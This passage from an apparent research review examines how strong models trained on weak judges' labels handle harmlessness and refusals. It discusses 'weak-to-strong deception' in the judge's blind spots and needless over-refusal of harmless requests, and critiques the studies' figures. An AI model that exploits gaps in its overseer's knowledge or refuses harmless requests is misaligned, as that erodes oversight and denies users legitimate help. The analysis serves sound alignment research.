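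They expected the filter to work under the explicit conflict, so they did not run it there. On pairs that the judge confidently gets right, the student would make few mistakes, so it would rarely receive the extra reward for favouring harm. This agrees with the calculation above, in which the explicit conflict does lasting damage only where the judge's confidence is low. The filter needs the correct labels in either condition, so it is useful for studying the cause but unavailable to someone who has only a weak judge.

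Bootstrapping through an intermediate model helped. In this procedure, the weak judge labels data for a mid-sized model, which then labels different data for Mistral-7B. The competing helpfulness objective appears only in the last step. The researchers tried every available model between each weak judge and Mistral. Scores were consistently lower than when the weak judge supervised Mistral directly, and accuracy was higher, but many losses remained in the strong-only region. Burns and colleagues had found no such benefit from bootstrapping on ChatGPT preference data.

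Yang and colleagues suggest that the intermediate model helps because it fills some gaps in the weak judge's knowledge, which leaves the student fewer opportunities to deceive. The improvement would be just as likely if the losses came from bad or missing supervision, because the intermediate model supplies better labels for some cases where the weak judge had low confidence.

### Choosing between responses is different from refusing

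None of these students wrote responses to be graded. In the electricity example, the student's "misaligned behaviour" was scoring the list of methods above the harmless alternative. If asked the question directly, the same student might have written a list of methods, a flat refusal or something else.

With SimPO, a model's confidence is

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{|y_c|}\log p(y_c\mid x)-\frac{1}{|y_r|}\log p(y_r\mid x)\right)$$

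where $y_c$ is the preferred response, $y_r$ the rejected one and $|y|$ the length in tokens. Confidence reaches 75% when the two averages differ by $\ln 3$, which means that a typical token of the preferred response is three times as probable as a typical token of the rejected one. This comparison can come out either way for two responses that the model would almost never write. If a response has 100 tokens with a typical probability of 0.3 each, the chance of writing exactly that response is about 1 in $10^{52}$. The DPO version divides each response's total log-probability by 50 whatever its length, and the researchers acknowledge that this may introduce a length bias.

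The tests also cover only one of the two kinds of refusal error. The score counts cases in which the conflict leads a student to favour a response labelled more harmful, so it would not detect needless refusals, such as refusing to explain how to kill a Python process.

One small follow-up comes closer to refusals because it used unanswerable questions, which an honest model should decline to answer. The researchers trained GPT-2 students on 400 weakly labelled pairs, added 2,000 helpfulness pairs as the competing objective, and found the same kind of losses. The test again measured a choice between two existing responses. GPT-4 had written all the preferred responses and a Llama 2 model all the rejected ones, so a student could have told many of them apart by style without recognizing that the question was unanswerable.

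### Do gains over the judge survive on unfamiliar data?

Another way to test a student beyond its judge's competence is to evaluate both on data unlike their training data. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* does this with three harmlessness datasets: Anthropic's, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL. The datasets differ in their requests, the length and style of their responses, and the rules for deciding which response is better. The weak judge learns from correct labels on half of one dataset's training data, then labels the other half for the student. The researchers test both models on the other two datasets without further training.

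The main transfer measure, absolute out-of-distribution gain, is the student's accuracy on the new dataset minus the judge's. A second measure also subtracts any shortfall in the student's accuracy relative to the judge's on the original dataset, so that a method gets no credit for improving on the new dataset at the expense of the original. The table shows gains in percentage points for 8-billion-parameter students trained on the weak labels without any special method.

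| Model family | Trained on | Gain on the same dataset | Gains on the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Anthropic | 3.09 | PKU 1.97, RAIL 0 |
| Llama | PKU | 4.91 | Anthropic 2.65, RAIL 2.26 |
| Llama | RAIL | 1.03 | Anthropic 2.44, PKU 2.04 |
| Qwen | Anthropic | 1.48 | PKU 2.05, RAIL 0.52 |
| Qwen | PKU | 0.82 | Anthropic 1.35, RAIL 1.85 |
| Qwen | RAIL | −0.51 | Anthropic 1.53, PKU 1.72 |

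Students beat their judges in 11 of the 12 transfers and tied in the other. Their average harmlessness gain over the judges was 1.7 points on new datasets, almost the same as the 1.8 on the original ones. This result is more encouraging than the paper's title suggests. The gains are small, though, and the smallest could be noise. The paper reports standard deviations across three runs, but more than a third of those for harmlessness are exactly 0.72 or 0.77, and none is higher than 0.77. That is odd for separate experiments, so I would not rely on the standard deviations to decide which gains are real.

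The students were, however, less accurate than a strong model trained on the new dataset, though mostly not because of the judge's mistakes. For example, the Llama judge trained on PKU was right on 61.6% of Anthropic's pairs, and its student on 64.2%, while a strong model trained on Anthropic's own correct labels reached 72.5%. A strong model trained on correct PKU labels managed only 64.9%, so replacing the weak labels with perfect ones would have closed less than a point of that gap. Across all the helpfulness and harmlessness transfers, the average gap was 6.37 points, of which 5.22 remained with correct labels from the original dataset.

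Some of the remaining gap may reflect different standards rather than poorer judgment, because a response labelled better in one dataset might be labelled worse under another's rules. A judge can also do well on unfamiliar data. The Llama judge trained on RAIL was right on 93.6% of PKU's pairs, compared with 85.9% for the judge trained on PKU itself.

The researchers also tested a remedy, called ANCHOR, that penalizes the student when its internal representations of responses drift from the original pretrained model's. ANCHOR raised the average gain on new harmlessness data only slightly, to about 2 points. It had a larger effect in some helpfulness experiments.

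In the PKU-to-Anthropic example, the judge was wrong on 38.4% of pairs and the student gained 2.65 points, so the student must have corrected at least 7% of the judge's errors. The study had no competing objective like the one that caused the losses in *Super(ficial)-alignment*, and it did not score written refusals.

### Later tests, and the missing one

No known replication sorts requests by what the weak judge knows and then grades the refusals a student writes. The closest follow-up, by Osooli and colleagues, has its own measure of blind-spot errors but still scores choices between given responses. Other researchers have taken the original finding as settled. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), which proposes that students use weak labels only when they need them, lists weak-to-strong deception among its limitations as an existing phenomenon.

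One reason to replicate the finding before relying on it is that the evidence for a related and better-known claim has been challenged. That claim is that reinforcement learning from human feedback can unintentionally teach models to mislead the people who judge them. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code behind it and attributed much of the evidence to major bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. After correcting one of the experiments, they found no support for the claim. Their work doesn't bear directly on the harmlessness experiments, which used different methods.

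Weak supervision can change what a strong model writes in situations that the training never covered. Onyame and colleagues trained small models on general examples of honesty, none of which involved insider trading. Larger students then wrote responses and learned to match a small model's token probabilities on them by minimizing reverse KL divergence. When the students worked in teams, with instructions to behave ethically and the firm's survival at stake, the share of runs in which they kept up a deception under questioning fell from 80% to 3%. The students had already been through SFT on honest responses, so the drop can't all be attributed to the small teachers. The experiment also measured honesty instead of refusal, and this result doesn't show whether students did worse in situations that their teachers handled badly.

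Two other studies grade written responses to harmful requests. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) trained students on the output of different reasoning models and measured how often attacks drew unsafe responses from the students. The choice of teacher affected the student's safety, but larger or more capable teachers did not reliably produce safer students. Students of smaller teachers tended to lose more of their general usefulness. These findings are compatible with the rising deception scores because the study measured how much unsafe behaviour there was, not where it occurred.

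*Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) has the design closest to the missing test, although it isn't about weak teachers. It uses harmful and benign requests, each either stated directly or rewritten as an attempt to get around a model's safeguards, with 250 test requests of each of the four types. A language model classifies each student response as a refusal or an answer, so the study can measure harmful compliance and over-refusal separately. Someone could add a weak teacher, record which requests it handles correctly, and compare the student's errors on those requests with its errors on the rest.

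That comparison would need a careful baseline, because refusal rates vary with the prompt template. With one template, the study's Gemma student refused 10% of benign requests before training and its teacher refused 32%, so copying the teacher would have raised over-refusal. With another, the student started at 19.5% and the teacher at 12%, so copying would have lowered over-refusal. In a blind-spot experiment, the effect of changing templates could therefore be mistaken for a change in how the student treats its teacher's errors.

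## Which signal takes the student further beyond its judge?

A fair test would train two copies of the same student from one weak model, one by imitation and one by optimization, and then grade the refusals they write. No published experiment seems to do all of this. Osooli and colleagues come closest by training students both ways on labels from the same weak models, but they grade the students' choices between existing responses.

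### Four ways to train on a weak model's labels

The weak model and the student were Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Meta had already trained both to follow instructions, so they probably refused many harmful requests before the experiment began. The researchers took 15,000 pairs of responses from each of two datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF, and split each dataset into three sets of 5,000. The experiment then had four steps:

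1. The weak model trains on the first set with human labels. It either imitates the preferred responses (SFT) or learns by reinforcement learning from a reward model fitted to the labels (RLHF).
2. The weak model reads each pair in the second set and picks the better response.
3. The student learns from those picks. An SFT student imitates the picked responses, and an RLAIF student trains with PPO against a reward model fitted to the picks.
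4. The researchers test both models on the third set, using human labels.

A model's confidence in a response depends on its average log-probability per token, as in the SimPO experiments of *Super(ficial)-alignment*. Let $C_s$ and $C_w$ be the student's and the weak model's confidence in the response that people preferred. The student is wrong when $C_s$ is below 0.5. The blind-spot score is the share of the student's errors that it makes confidently while the weak model is undecided:

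$$d_\tau = \frac{\#\{C_s < 0.5-\tau \;\text{ and }\; |C_w - 0.5| < \tau\}}{\#\{C_s < 0.5\}}$$

At a threshold $\tau$ of 0.25, the score counts an error when the student's confidence in the correct response is below 25% and the weak model's is between 25% and 75%. Unlike the deception score in *Super(ficial)-alignment*, it doesn't require a strong ceiling.

The accuracies in the last column follow from the published error counts.

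| Dataset | Weak model trained by | Student trained by | Blind-spot score | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | SFT | SFT | 0.002 | 50.1% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | SFT | RLAIF | 0.019 | 49.7% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | RLHF | SFT | 0.006 | 50.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | RLHF | RLAIF | 0.457 | 53.2% |
| HH-RLHF | SFT | SFT | 0.023 | 50.2% |
| HH-RLHF | SFT | RLAIF | 0.162 | 44.0% |
| HH-RLHF | RLHF | SFT | 0.040 | 50.0% |
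| HH-RLHF | RLHF | RLAIF | 0.073 | 45.6% |

For each weak model, the RLAIF student had a higher blind-spot score than the SFT student, by a factor ranging from about 2 to about 76. At face value, optimization made students far more likely to be confidently wrong where their judge was undecided.

### Students no better than a coin toss

The accuracies make that conclusion hard to defend. Guessing would give 50%, and no student did much better. The two RLAIF students on HH-RLHF scored 4 to 6 percentage points below that, several times the sampling error of about 0.7 points. The student with the highest blind-spot score was also the most accurate of the eight.

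Osooli and colleagues don't report how accurate the weak judges were, but their other figures allow an estimate. For the second set, they calculate the weak model's confidence in the response people preferred and in the response it picked. These two numbers are equal when the pick agrees with the human label and add up to 1 when it doesn't. Their covariance divided by their variance is therefore roughly the rate of agreement minus the rate of disagreement, with more weight on pairs where the weak model's confidence is far from 50%. The ratio is between −0.03 and 0.04, so the judges agreed with people on about 49% to 52% of pairs.

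If this estimate is right, the labels contained almost no information about harmlessness. That would be surprising, because the judges in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* were smaller and did much better. The cause may be how the weak model picked between responses. For example, if it nearly always chose the first one, its picks would match people's about half the time, however well it could detect harm.

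No student could learn much about harmlessness from such labels, whether by imitation or optimization, so the experiment can't show which signal takes a student further beyond a competent judge.

### What the blind-spot score picks up instead

Like the deception score, the blind-spot score doesn't measure how many errors a student makes. A student can get every pair wrong and still score zero, as long as its confidence in the correct response never falls below 25%.

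On PKU-SafeRLHF, the weak model was also undecided about most pairs. Its confidence had a standard deviation of about 0.12 to 0.13, so the "blind spot" from 25% to 75% extended about two standard deviations in each direction. The score was therefore little more than the share of the student's errors that were confident.

This also affects the paper's main finding, that blind-spot scores are highest where the student's confidence varies most. Across the eight settings, the rank correlation between the two is 0.93 (1 would mean they rank the settings identically), and it is still 0.89 without the most extreme setting. But if a student is right about half the time, spreading its confidence further from 50% will almost automatically produce more confident errors. It will also produce more confident correct choices, which the score ignores. Osooli and colleagues call their correlations exploratory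 and suggest that variance could serve as an early warning, but they have not tested whether reducing it prevents errors.

Still, the RLAIF students were more opinionated than the SFT students, likely because optimization amplified the judge's preferences. If a weak judge consistently preferred longer responses, for instance, RLAIF could make the student confident in preferring them too, without teaching it anything about harm.

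A second measure in the paper also counts the student's confident errors on pairs where the weak model was confidently wrong, which helps to separate inherited errors from the student's own. For the RLAIF student of the RLHF judge on HH-RLHF, including these pairs raises the score from 0.073 to 0.300, so the judge had confidently made about three quarters of the counted errors too. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the same pipeline's score rises only from 0.457 to 0.486, so most of the counted errors there were the student's own.

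One inconsistency bears on the score of 0.457. At a threshold of 0.3, the researchers count 847 test pairs, or 17%, on which this student's confidence was below 20% and the judge was undecided. A separate table gives the student's confidence a mean of 0.502 and a standard deviation of 0.117. Whatever the shape of the distribution, those values limit the share of pairs below 20% to

$$\frac{0.117^2}{0.117^2 + (0.502-0.2)^2} \approx 13\%$$

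The two tables can't both be right. If the rows for each dataset were in reverse order, the standard deviations would closely match variances reported elsewhere in the paper, and this student's would be 0.291, which is compatible with the 847 pairs. A mix-up of rows is therefore more likely than a mistake in the blind-spot scores, although the researchers say the two measures of spread aren't directly comparable.

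### A bound that cannot show improvement

Osooli and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the student's error. If $R_w$ is the weak model's average squared error and $M$ is the misfit between the two models, then

$$\text{student's error} \le \big(\sqrt{R_w} + \sqrt{M}\big)^2$$

This limit holds for any student, even if the functions it can learn don't form a convex set. But it is much less informative than the misfit theorem of Charikar and colleagues, which subtracts the misfit from the weak model's error, because this limit rises as the student disagrees more with its judge. In the earlier example of two paraphrased requests, the student's error was 0.16, but the new limit is 0.42. The limit is never lower than the weak model's error, so we can't use it to show that a student improved on its judge.

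### When a stronger model writes or judges

The evidence about the two signals is better when the supervisor is stronger than the student, though it comes from older models and general instruction-following. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024), Sharma, Keh and colleagues asked whether GPT-4 and Claude were more useful as writers or as judges. Their students included Llama, Mistral, Yi and DeepSeek models, and the prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations.

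The imitation students learned from responses to all the prompts. The AI-feedback students went through two stages, in the same order as in *Constitutional AI*. They first imitated responses to a tenth of the prompts, then trained with DPO on verdicts about pairs of responses to the rest. In each pair, one response came from the model that had supplied the demonstrations and the other came from the student after its first stage.

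The researchers measured how often a judge preferred the student's responses to those of an older OpenAI model on 805 test instructions. The judge was the same model, with the same prompt, that had judged the training pairs. This should have favoured the students trained on its verdicts.

Adding verdicts from GPT-4 or Claude could raise the win rate by more than 10 percentage points over imitation alone when the demonstrations came from GPT-3.5. But students that only imitated GPT-4's or Claude's responses did as well or better. The verdicts added little or nothing when the stronger model also supplied the demonstrations. Sharma and colleagues conclude that AI feedback had helped mainly because earlier pipelines used a less capable model to write the demonstrations than to judge the responses.

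The researchers illustrate this with 100 possible responses ranked by quality. The teacher's responses cluster around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. One copy of the student imitates 500,000 of the teacher's responses. For another copy, the researchers compare 500,000 pairs of the student's own responses, using the responses' true quality to decide the winners. They fit a reward model to the results and calculate the optimal policy with $\beta = 0.1$. The second copy improves, but the imitator ends up with higher average quality.

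The second copy falls behind because the student almost never writes anything as good as the teacher's typical response, so the comparisons contain no responses of that quality to reward. A smaller $\beta$ would help only until the student began exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Sharma and colleagues note that optimizing against judgments could work better than imitation if the student's own samples included responses above the 80th percentile.

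The researchers also swapped the comparison data of two students. Mistral 7B had a win rate of 71.1% after training on comparisons involving its own responses and 68.5% after training on those involving Llama 7B's. The Llama model's win rates were 45.0% with its own responses and 47.6% with Mistral's. These differences are close to the margin of error, so it mattered little whose responses the judge had compared. This is some evidence that a student doesn't need judgments of its own responses, but it is weak because half the responses in each dataset came from the teacher.

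### When the teacher is weaker

If the weak model instead writes around the 40th percentile and the student around the 80th, imitation pulls the student down, whereas training on comparisons of its own responses starts from a high level. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) says a central problem in learning from weaker models is that direct imitation holds the student to a less capable policy and damages general abilities it already has. But the toxicity test by Ye and colleagues showed that the student doesn't always end up at its teacher's level.

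Consider an invented case in which a safe request sounds dangerous. A flat refusal is worth 0, a vague answer 0.5 and a good answer 1. Suppose that the judge prefers the better of two neighbouring kinds of response 70% of the time, and that a reward model fits its verdicts exactly. Each step up in quality then raises the score by $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or 0.85. With $\beta = 0.5$, the formula for the optimal policy gives these results:

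| Policy | Refusal | Vague answer | Good answer | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 60% | 38% | 2% | 0.21 |
| Student before training | 30% | 50% | 20% | 0.45 |
| Student that imitates the weak model perfectly | 60% | 38% | 2% | 0.21 |
| Student optimized against the judge | 3% | 30% | 66% | 0.81 |
| Same, but the judge prefers the worse response 70% of the time | 75% | 23% | 2% | 0.13 |
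| Optimization that starts from the weak model's policy, with the better judge | 18% | 63% | 18% | 0.50 |

The weak model almost never writes a good answer. If it can recognize one, its judgments teach the student to write far better answers than the weak model could. But if it systematically prefers refusals, the student ends up worse than the weak model. So judging is the better use of a weak model only if it judges that kind of request reliably. The 7-billion-parameter judge in *RLCD*, for example, would have been more useful writing responses than judging them.

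*Weak-to-strong Generalization via Formative Learning from Student Demonstrations & Teacher Evaluation*, a 2025 workshop paper, argues that students overfit to weak supervision because such training implicitly ties their policy to the weak model's. In its method, EVE, the student rather than the teacher provides demonstrations, the weak teacher evaluates them, and training ties the student to its own starting policy. The last row of the table illustrates the argument with an invented case. Training with the same judge produces a student worth 0.81 when it starts from the student's policy and 0.50 when it starts from the weak model's.

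The standard reinforcement-learning objective already penalizes movement away from the student's starting policy, so this argument supports optimization in general, not just EVE. The paper claims that EVE significantly outperforms existing weak-to-strong methods and is more robust to unreliable feedback than plain SFT. Its abstract names no safety task and gives no figures, so the claim can't serve as evidence about refusals.

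### Does the rejected response help?

Two other studies compare imitation with preference optimization on safety data, but without a weak judge. In both, the imitating student learns only from preferred responses, while the optimized student also learns to avoid rejected ones. The studies therefore test only how much the rejected responses add.

In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) trained the 8-billion-parameter model Aya 23 in six languages. Two larger models wrote responses to harmful prompts, and GPT-4 chose the better one in each pair. Safety data made up 15% of the training mixture, and the rest was general-purpose. One student imitated the preferred responses (SFT), one used DPO alone, and one did SFT before DPO.

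| Training | Harmful responses, rated by GPT-4 | Harmful responses, rated by people | Win rate against the original model on general tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.8% | 56.7% | n/a |
| SFT on preferred responses | 11.2% | 25.6% | 67.4% |
| DPO only | 22.3% | 38.3% | 48% |
| SFT, then DPO | 14.4% | 30.5% | 71% |

On a larger test with the same prompts in every language, harmful responses fell by 56.6% after SFT and by 54.7% after SFT and DPO. Adding DPO made the student slightly better at general tasks but no safer. DPO alone was clearly worse for both safety and general tasks, which suggests that most of the improvement came from imitation.

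People marked roughly twice as many responses as harmful as GPT-4 did, and the two agreed on only 67% to 82% of cases, which Aakanksha and colleagues describe as high agreement. People and GPT-4 ranked the students in the same order, so the comparison between students still holds, but GPT-4's percentages of harmful responses look too low. The researchers also didn't check whether any student refused more safe requests.

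The researchers also trained a student to imitate a randomly chosen response from each pair. Compared with this baseline, imitating the responses that GPT-4 preferred improved safety by 7.4%, or by 12.2% when all the training data was about safety. A good enough judge can therefore improve what a student writes by choosing between two existing responses. Osooli and colleagues gave their SFT students this type of signal too.

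*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) measured both kinds of refusal error. It compared three ways of training three pretrained models: ordinary SFT, SFT on responses that begin by reasoning about whether the request is safe, and ORPO. ORPO adds a term to the SFT loss that makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, so its students also imitate the preferred responses. The harmful requests came from two benchmarks in which most are disguised, and the safe ones came from XSTest.

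| Model | Training | Harmful compliance, first benchmark | Harmful compliance, second benchmark | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| | SFT | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| | SFT with reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| | ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| | SFT | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| | SFT with reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
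| | ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | None | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| | SFT | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| | SFT with reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| | ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

ORPO led to less harmful compliance than SFT on every model and benchmark. It also led to less over-refusal, though on Gemma the difference was within the margin of error. This is the best evidence here that preference optimization can reduce both kinds of error at once. Even so, ORPO students refused about a third of the safe requests, far more than before training.

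The training data may explain part of ORPO's advantage. Nguyen and colleagues describe the data as matched, but the SFT students trained on 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. ORPO needs preference pairs, so the researchers looked up those 4,000 prompts in the original safety dataset and obtained 11,179 training examples. The ORPO students therefore probably trained on nearly three times as many safety examples and few or no ordinary ones. This difference could explain their lower harmful compliance, but it makes their lower over-refusal more surprising.

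The content of the demonstrations also mattered. Adding reasoning to them, while keeping the SFT objective, nearly eliminated over-refusal on Gemma and cut it by more than half on Qwen. However, the researchers identified refusals by searching for stock phrases, so they may have missed some that were worded differently. Both alternatives to plain SFT also seem to have reduced general knowledge somewhat. On a test of 200 questions, the Llama student scored 35.5% after SFT, 31.5% after SFT with reasoning and 28.5% after ORPO, although differences of this size are uncertain with so few questions. No method produced refusals that were robust in every respect tested.

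ORPO's use of rejected responses could become a disadvantage when the judge is weak. Suppose the judge prefers a needless refusal to a good explanation of how to kill a Python process. SFT trains the student to imitate the refusal. ORPO does too, but it also makes the explanation less likely relative to the refusal. Neither study tested how often a judge can be wrong before this harm outweighs the benefit of using rejected responses.

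### The comparisons side by side

This table also includes earlier experiments with weak supervisors, because the studies with the clearest results mostly used strong ones.

| Study | Supervisor | Student | Signal | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osooli and colleagues | Weaker: Llama, 3 billion parameters | Llama, 8 billion | SFT on picked responses, or RLAIF on the picks | Choice between two responses | SFT about 50% accurate, RLAIF 44% to 53%; more confident errors with RLAIF |
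| *Super(ficial)-alignment*, SimPO experiments | Weaker: GPT-2 and OPT models | Models up to Mistral 7B | SFT on preferred responses, then SimPO | Choice between two responses | Many students no better than their judges |
| Ye and colleagues | Weaker: GPT-1 and small GPT-2 models | Larger GPT-2 | Imitation | Toxicity of written text | Student less toxic than the weak model |
| Mu and colleagues | Weaker graders, with help from the largest model | Medium-sized OpenAI model | Rule-based scores | Written responses | Similar safety, but more over-refusal with smaller graders |
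| *Weak-to-strong Generalization via Formative Learning from Student Demonstrations & Teacher Evaluation* | Weaker teacher | Stronger student | Teacher's evaluation of student demonstrations | No safety task named | Claimed gains over existing methods |
| Sharma and colleagues | Stronger: GPT-4 or Claude | Several open models | Imitation, or AI feedback after SFT | Win rate on general instructions | Imitation matched or beat AI feedback |
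| Aakanksha and colleagues | Stronger: GPT-4 | Aya 23, 8 billion | SFT, or SFT followed by DPO | Harmful written responses | Down 56.6% with SFT, 54.7% with both |
| Nguyen and colleagues | No weak judge: existing safety data | Three models of 8 to 9 billion | SFT, or ORPO | Both refusal errors in written responses | ORPO lower on harmful compliance and usually on over-refusal, with different training data |

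## Can filtering, critique or a mix of signals do better?

Most of the students described so far learned from every label the weak model produced. Researchers have since tried to get more out of the same weak model by giving its doubtful labels less weight, copying only the change that preference training made in it, combining it with other weak models, or asking it for advice instead of a verdict. Several of these methods have results on harmlessness data, but none of the main results separates harmful compliance from over-refusal.

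### Giving confident labels more weight

A weak judge scores some pairs of responses almost equally and others far apart, which gives some indication of how reliable each verdict is. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, turn this difference into a training weight. Their judges are very small, with about 125 or 500 million parameters. In the main experiments, the judge learns from 30% of the human-labelled pairs and then labels the other 70% for the student. If it gives its preferred response a score of $s(x,y_w)$ and the other response $s(x,y_l)$, the pair's weight is

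$$c = 2\Big(\sigma\big(s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l)\big) - 0.5\Big)$$

A pair's weight $c$ is 0 when the judge is 50% confident in its choice, 0.5 at 75% confidence and 0.9 at 95%. The student first imitates the responses that the judge preferred, then trains on the pairs with DPO, where $c$ multiplies the loss on each pair.

Afzali and colleagues have the student and its earlier SFT version respond to the same prompts, and score both responses with a separate reward model. They report the percentage of prompts on which the student scores higher. The table gives the results for the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF.

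| Labels used to train the student | OPT, 1.3 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels, all pairs | 69.2% | 65.7% |
| Human labels, 70% of pairs | 66.2% | 65.1% |
| Weak labels, same 70%, no weights | 67.4% | 66.9% |
| Only the most confident 30% of those weak labels | 72.3% | 70.6% |
| Weak labels, same 70%, weighted by confidence | 72.9% | 72.0% |

Weighted weak labels did better than a full set of human labels, even though the judges agreed with people on only 69% and 65% of harmlessness pairs. One likely reason is that human labels contain random errors, some of which the judge averages out. A 7-billion-parameter judge agreed with people only 3.6 percentage points more often than a 0.5-billion-parameter one, which suggests that the labels are hard to predict. Another possible reason is that the weak judge and the reward model that scores the students both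 give higher scores to responses with the same superficial features.

The advantage over human labels is less certain than it looks in the table. Each student is compared with its own SFT version, and the students trained on human labels had imitated different responses during SFT. A student can therefore get a higher percentage because its SFT version was worse. When the researchers compared the final Qwen students directly, the reward model still scored the one trained on weak labels higher more than half the time.

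On the combined harmlessness and helpfulness data, however, full human labels were better for the OPT student, at 71.9% against 69.9%. Two tables seem to describe the same OPT student trained on human labels for 70% of this data, but its score is 64.4% in one and 71.5% in the other, a discrepancy larger than most of the reported gains. With human labels for 20% of the pairs, the weighted method reached 70.3%, against 69.7% for full human labels, but the difference is too small to tell from single runs which is better.

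### Why errors can stay in the blind spot

Yang and colleagues found that keeping only the labels their judge got right with confidence did not lower the deception scores. This result is compatible with the gains from confidence weighting, because the two studies measured different things. Weighting removes most of the training signal from pairs the judge is unsure about, so a student can improve on other pairs while learning little about those.

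Suppose a judge is confident about 700 of 1,000 test pairs and unsure about the other 300.

| Student | Right where the judge is confident | Right where it is unsure | Overall accuracy | Share of errors where it is unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without weights | 560 of 700 | 165 of 300 | 72.5% | 49% |
| Trained with weights | 616 of 700 | 150 of 300 | 76.6% | 64% |

In this invented case, overall accuracy rises by 4 points even though the student gets slightly worse in the blind spot. For the same reason, Osooli and colleagues argue that researchers need to look beyond aggregate accuracy.

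Weighting also does harm when the judge is confidently wrong. Suppose 12 similar pairs each compare a needless refusal with a good explanation of how to kill a Python process. The judge picks the explanation nine times with 60% confidence and the refusal three times with 90% confidence. The explanation wins 9 to 3 without weights, but if those choices are weighted 0.2 and 0.8, the refusal wins 2.4 to 1.8 and the student learns to refuse. The filter that Yang and colleagues used would have removed the three confident mistakes, but it needed the correct labels to find them.

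In one of Afzali and colleagues' examples, a user asks how to hack into someone's bank account, and both responses suggest ways to defraud people. The judge is almost undecided, so the pair gets a weight of only 0.06. DPO then hardly reinforces either response, which partly solves the problem that a pairwise verdict can't reject both. But neither response is a refusal, so the student doesn't learn to refuse from this pair. The weights also don't seem to apply to the SFT stage, so the student still imitates whichever response the judge picked.

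The researchers also trained judges on helpfulness pairs mixed with harmlessness pairs whose labels they had reversed. As the proportion of reversed pairs rose from 5% to 20%, the student's result on harmlessness prompts fell from 69.3% to 65.1% with weighting, and from 70.1% to 62.2% with an earlier method that doesn't use weights. Weighting therefore reduced the effect of a biased judge but didn't remove it.

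### Copying the change instead of the behaviour

Imitation can pull a student down to the weak model's level. Zhu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, try to avoid this by teaching the student only what changed in the weak model when they trained it on human preferences. They keep a copy of the weak model from before that training. For each response in a dataset, they calculate how much the training raised or lowered the weak model's probability of writing it. The student then learns to change its own probability in proportion, by minimizing

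$$\frac{1}{|y|}\left(\gamma \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(y \mid x)}\right)^2$$

Here $\pi_{\text{before}}$ and $\pi_{\text{after}}$ are the two versions of the weak model, and $\gamma$ controls how strongly the student responds to the difference between them. The weak model writes nothing, and the student doesn't need rejected responses. Zhu and colleagues derive the loss from an ideal policy in which the student's original probabilities are multiplied by the weak model's change:

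$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\gamma}$$

Suppose preference training raised the weak model's refusal rate on a dangerous request from 20% to 60%, which multiplies the odds of refusal by 6. A student that already refuses 90% of the time would rise to about 98% at $\gamma = 1$. If it imitated the weak model perfectly, it would drop to 60%.

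Under the same formula, slight overcaution in the weak model can become a serious problem in the student. Suppose preference training also raised the weak model's refusal rate on a harmless request from 5% to 10%, and the student starts at 1%. The student would refuse about 2% of the time at $\gamma = 1$, but about 95% at $\gamma = 0.1$, the value that Zhu and colleagues used in their dialogue experiment. Real training only approximates the ideal policy, but a small $\gamma$ still magnifies whatever the weak model learned, including its mistakes.

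This magnification probably helps explain the main result, which the researchers say they can't account for. Preference training raised a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, only from 2.4% to 4.0%. When a 7-billion-parameter student copied that change, its win rate rose from 39.7% to 49.6%. Training the student directly on the same preference data with DPO left its win rate at 39.3%.

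The dialogue experiment comes closest to testing refusals. It used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness conversations, in which the model has to answer politely or refuse. GPT-4o-mini compared the student's responses with the ones people had preferred, and the student did better than one trained directly with DPO. Zhu and colleagues report a single win rate for both kinds of conversation, so the improvement could have come entirely from more helpful answers. They also state that they did not consider safety when designing the loss.

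### Several weak models and a supply of bad examples

Lyu, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *MACPO*, use three weak models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to train a Llama 2 student with 70 billion. The weak models first learn from correct responses, and the student imitates the responses they write to new requests. The method then repeats the following steps for three rounds:

1. Each weak model writes a response to every request. The student calculates how predictable it finds each one, and the most predictable becomes the preferred response.
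2. A second copy of the student writes the rejected response. Lyu and colleagues prepared this copy by training it to imitate weak models that had learned from bad examples.
3. The student trains on these pairs with DPO, plus an SFT term for the preferred response.
4. The weak models train in the same way, with the student's responses as their preferred examples and bad responses from their own negatively trained copies.

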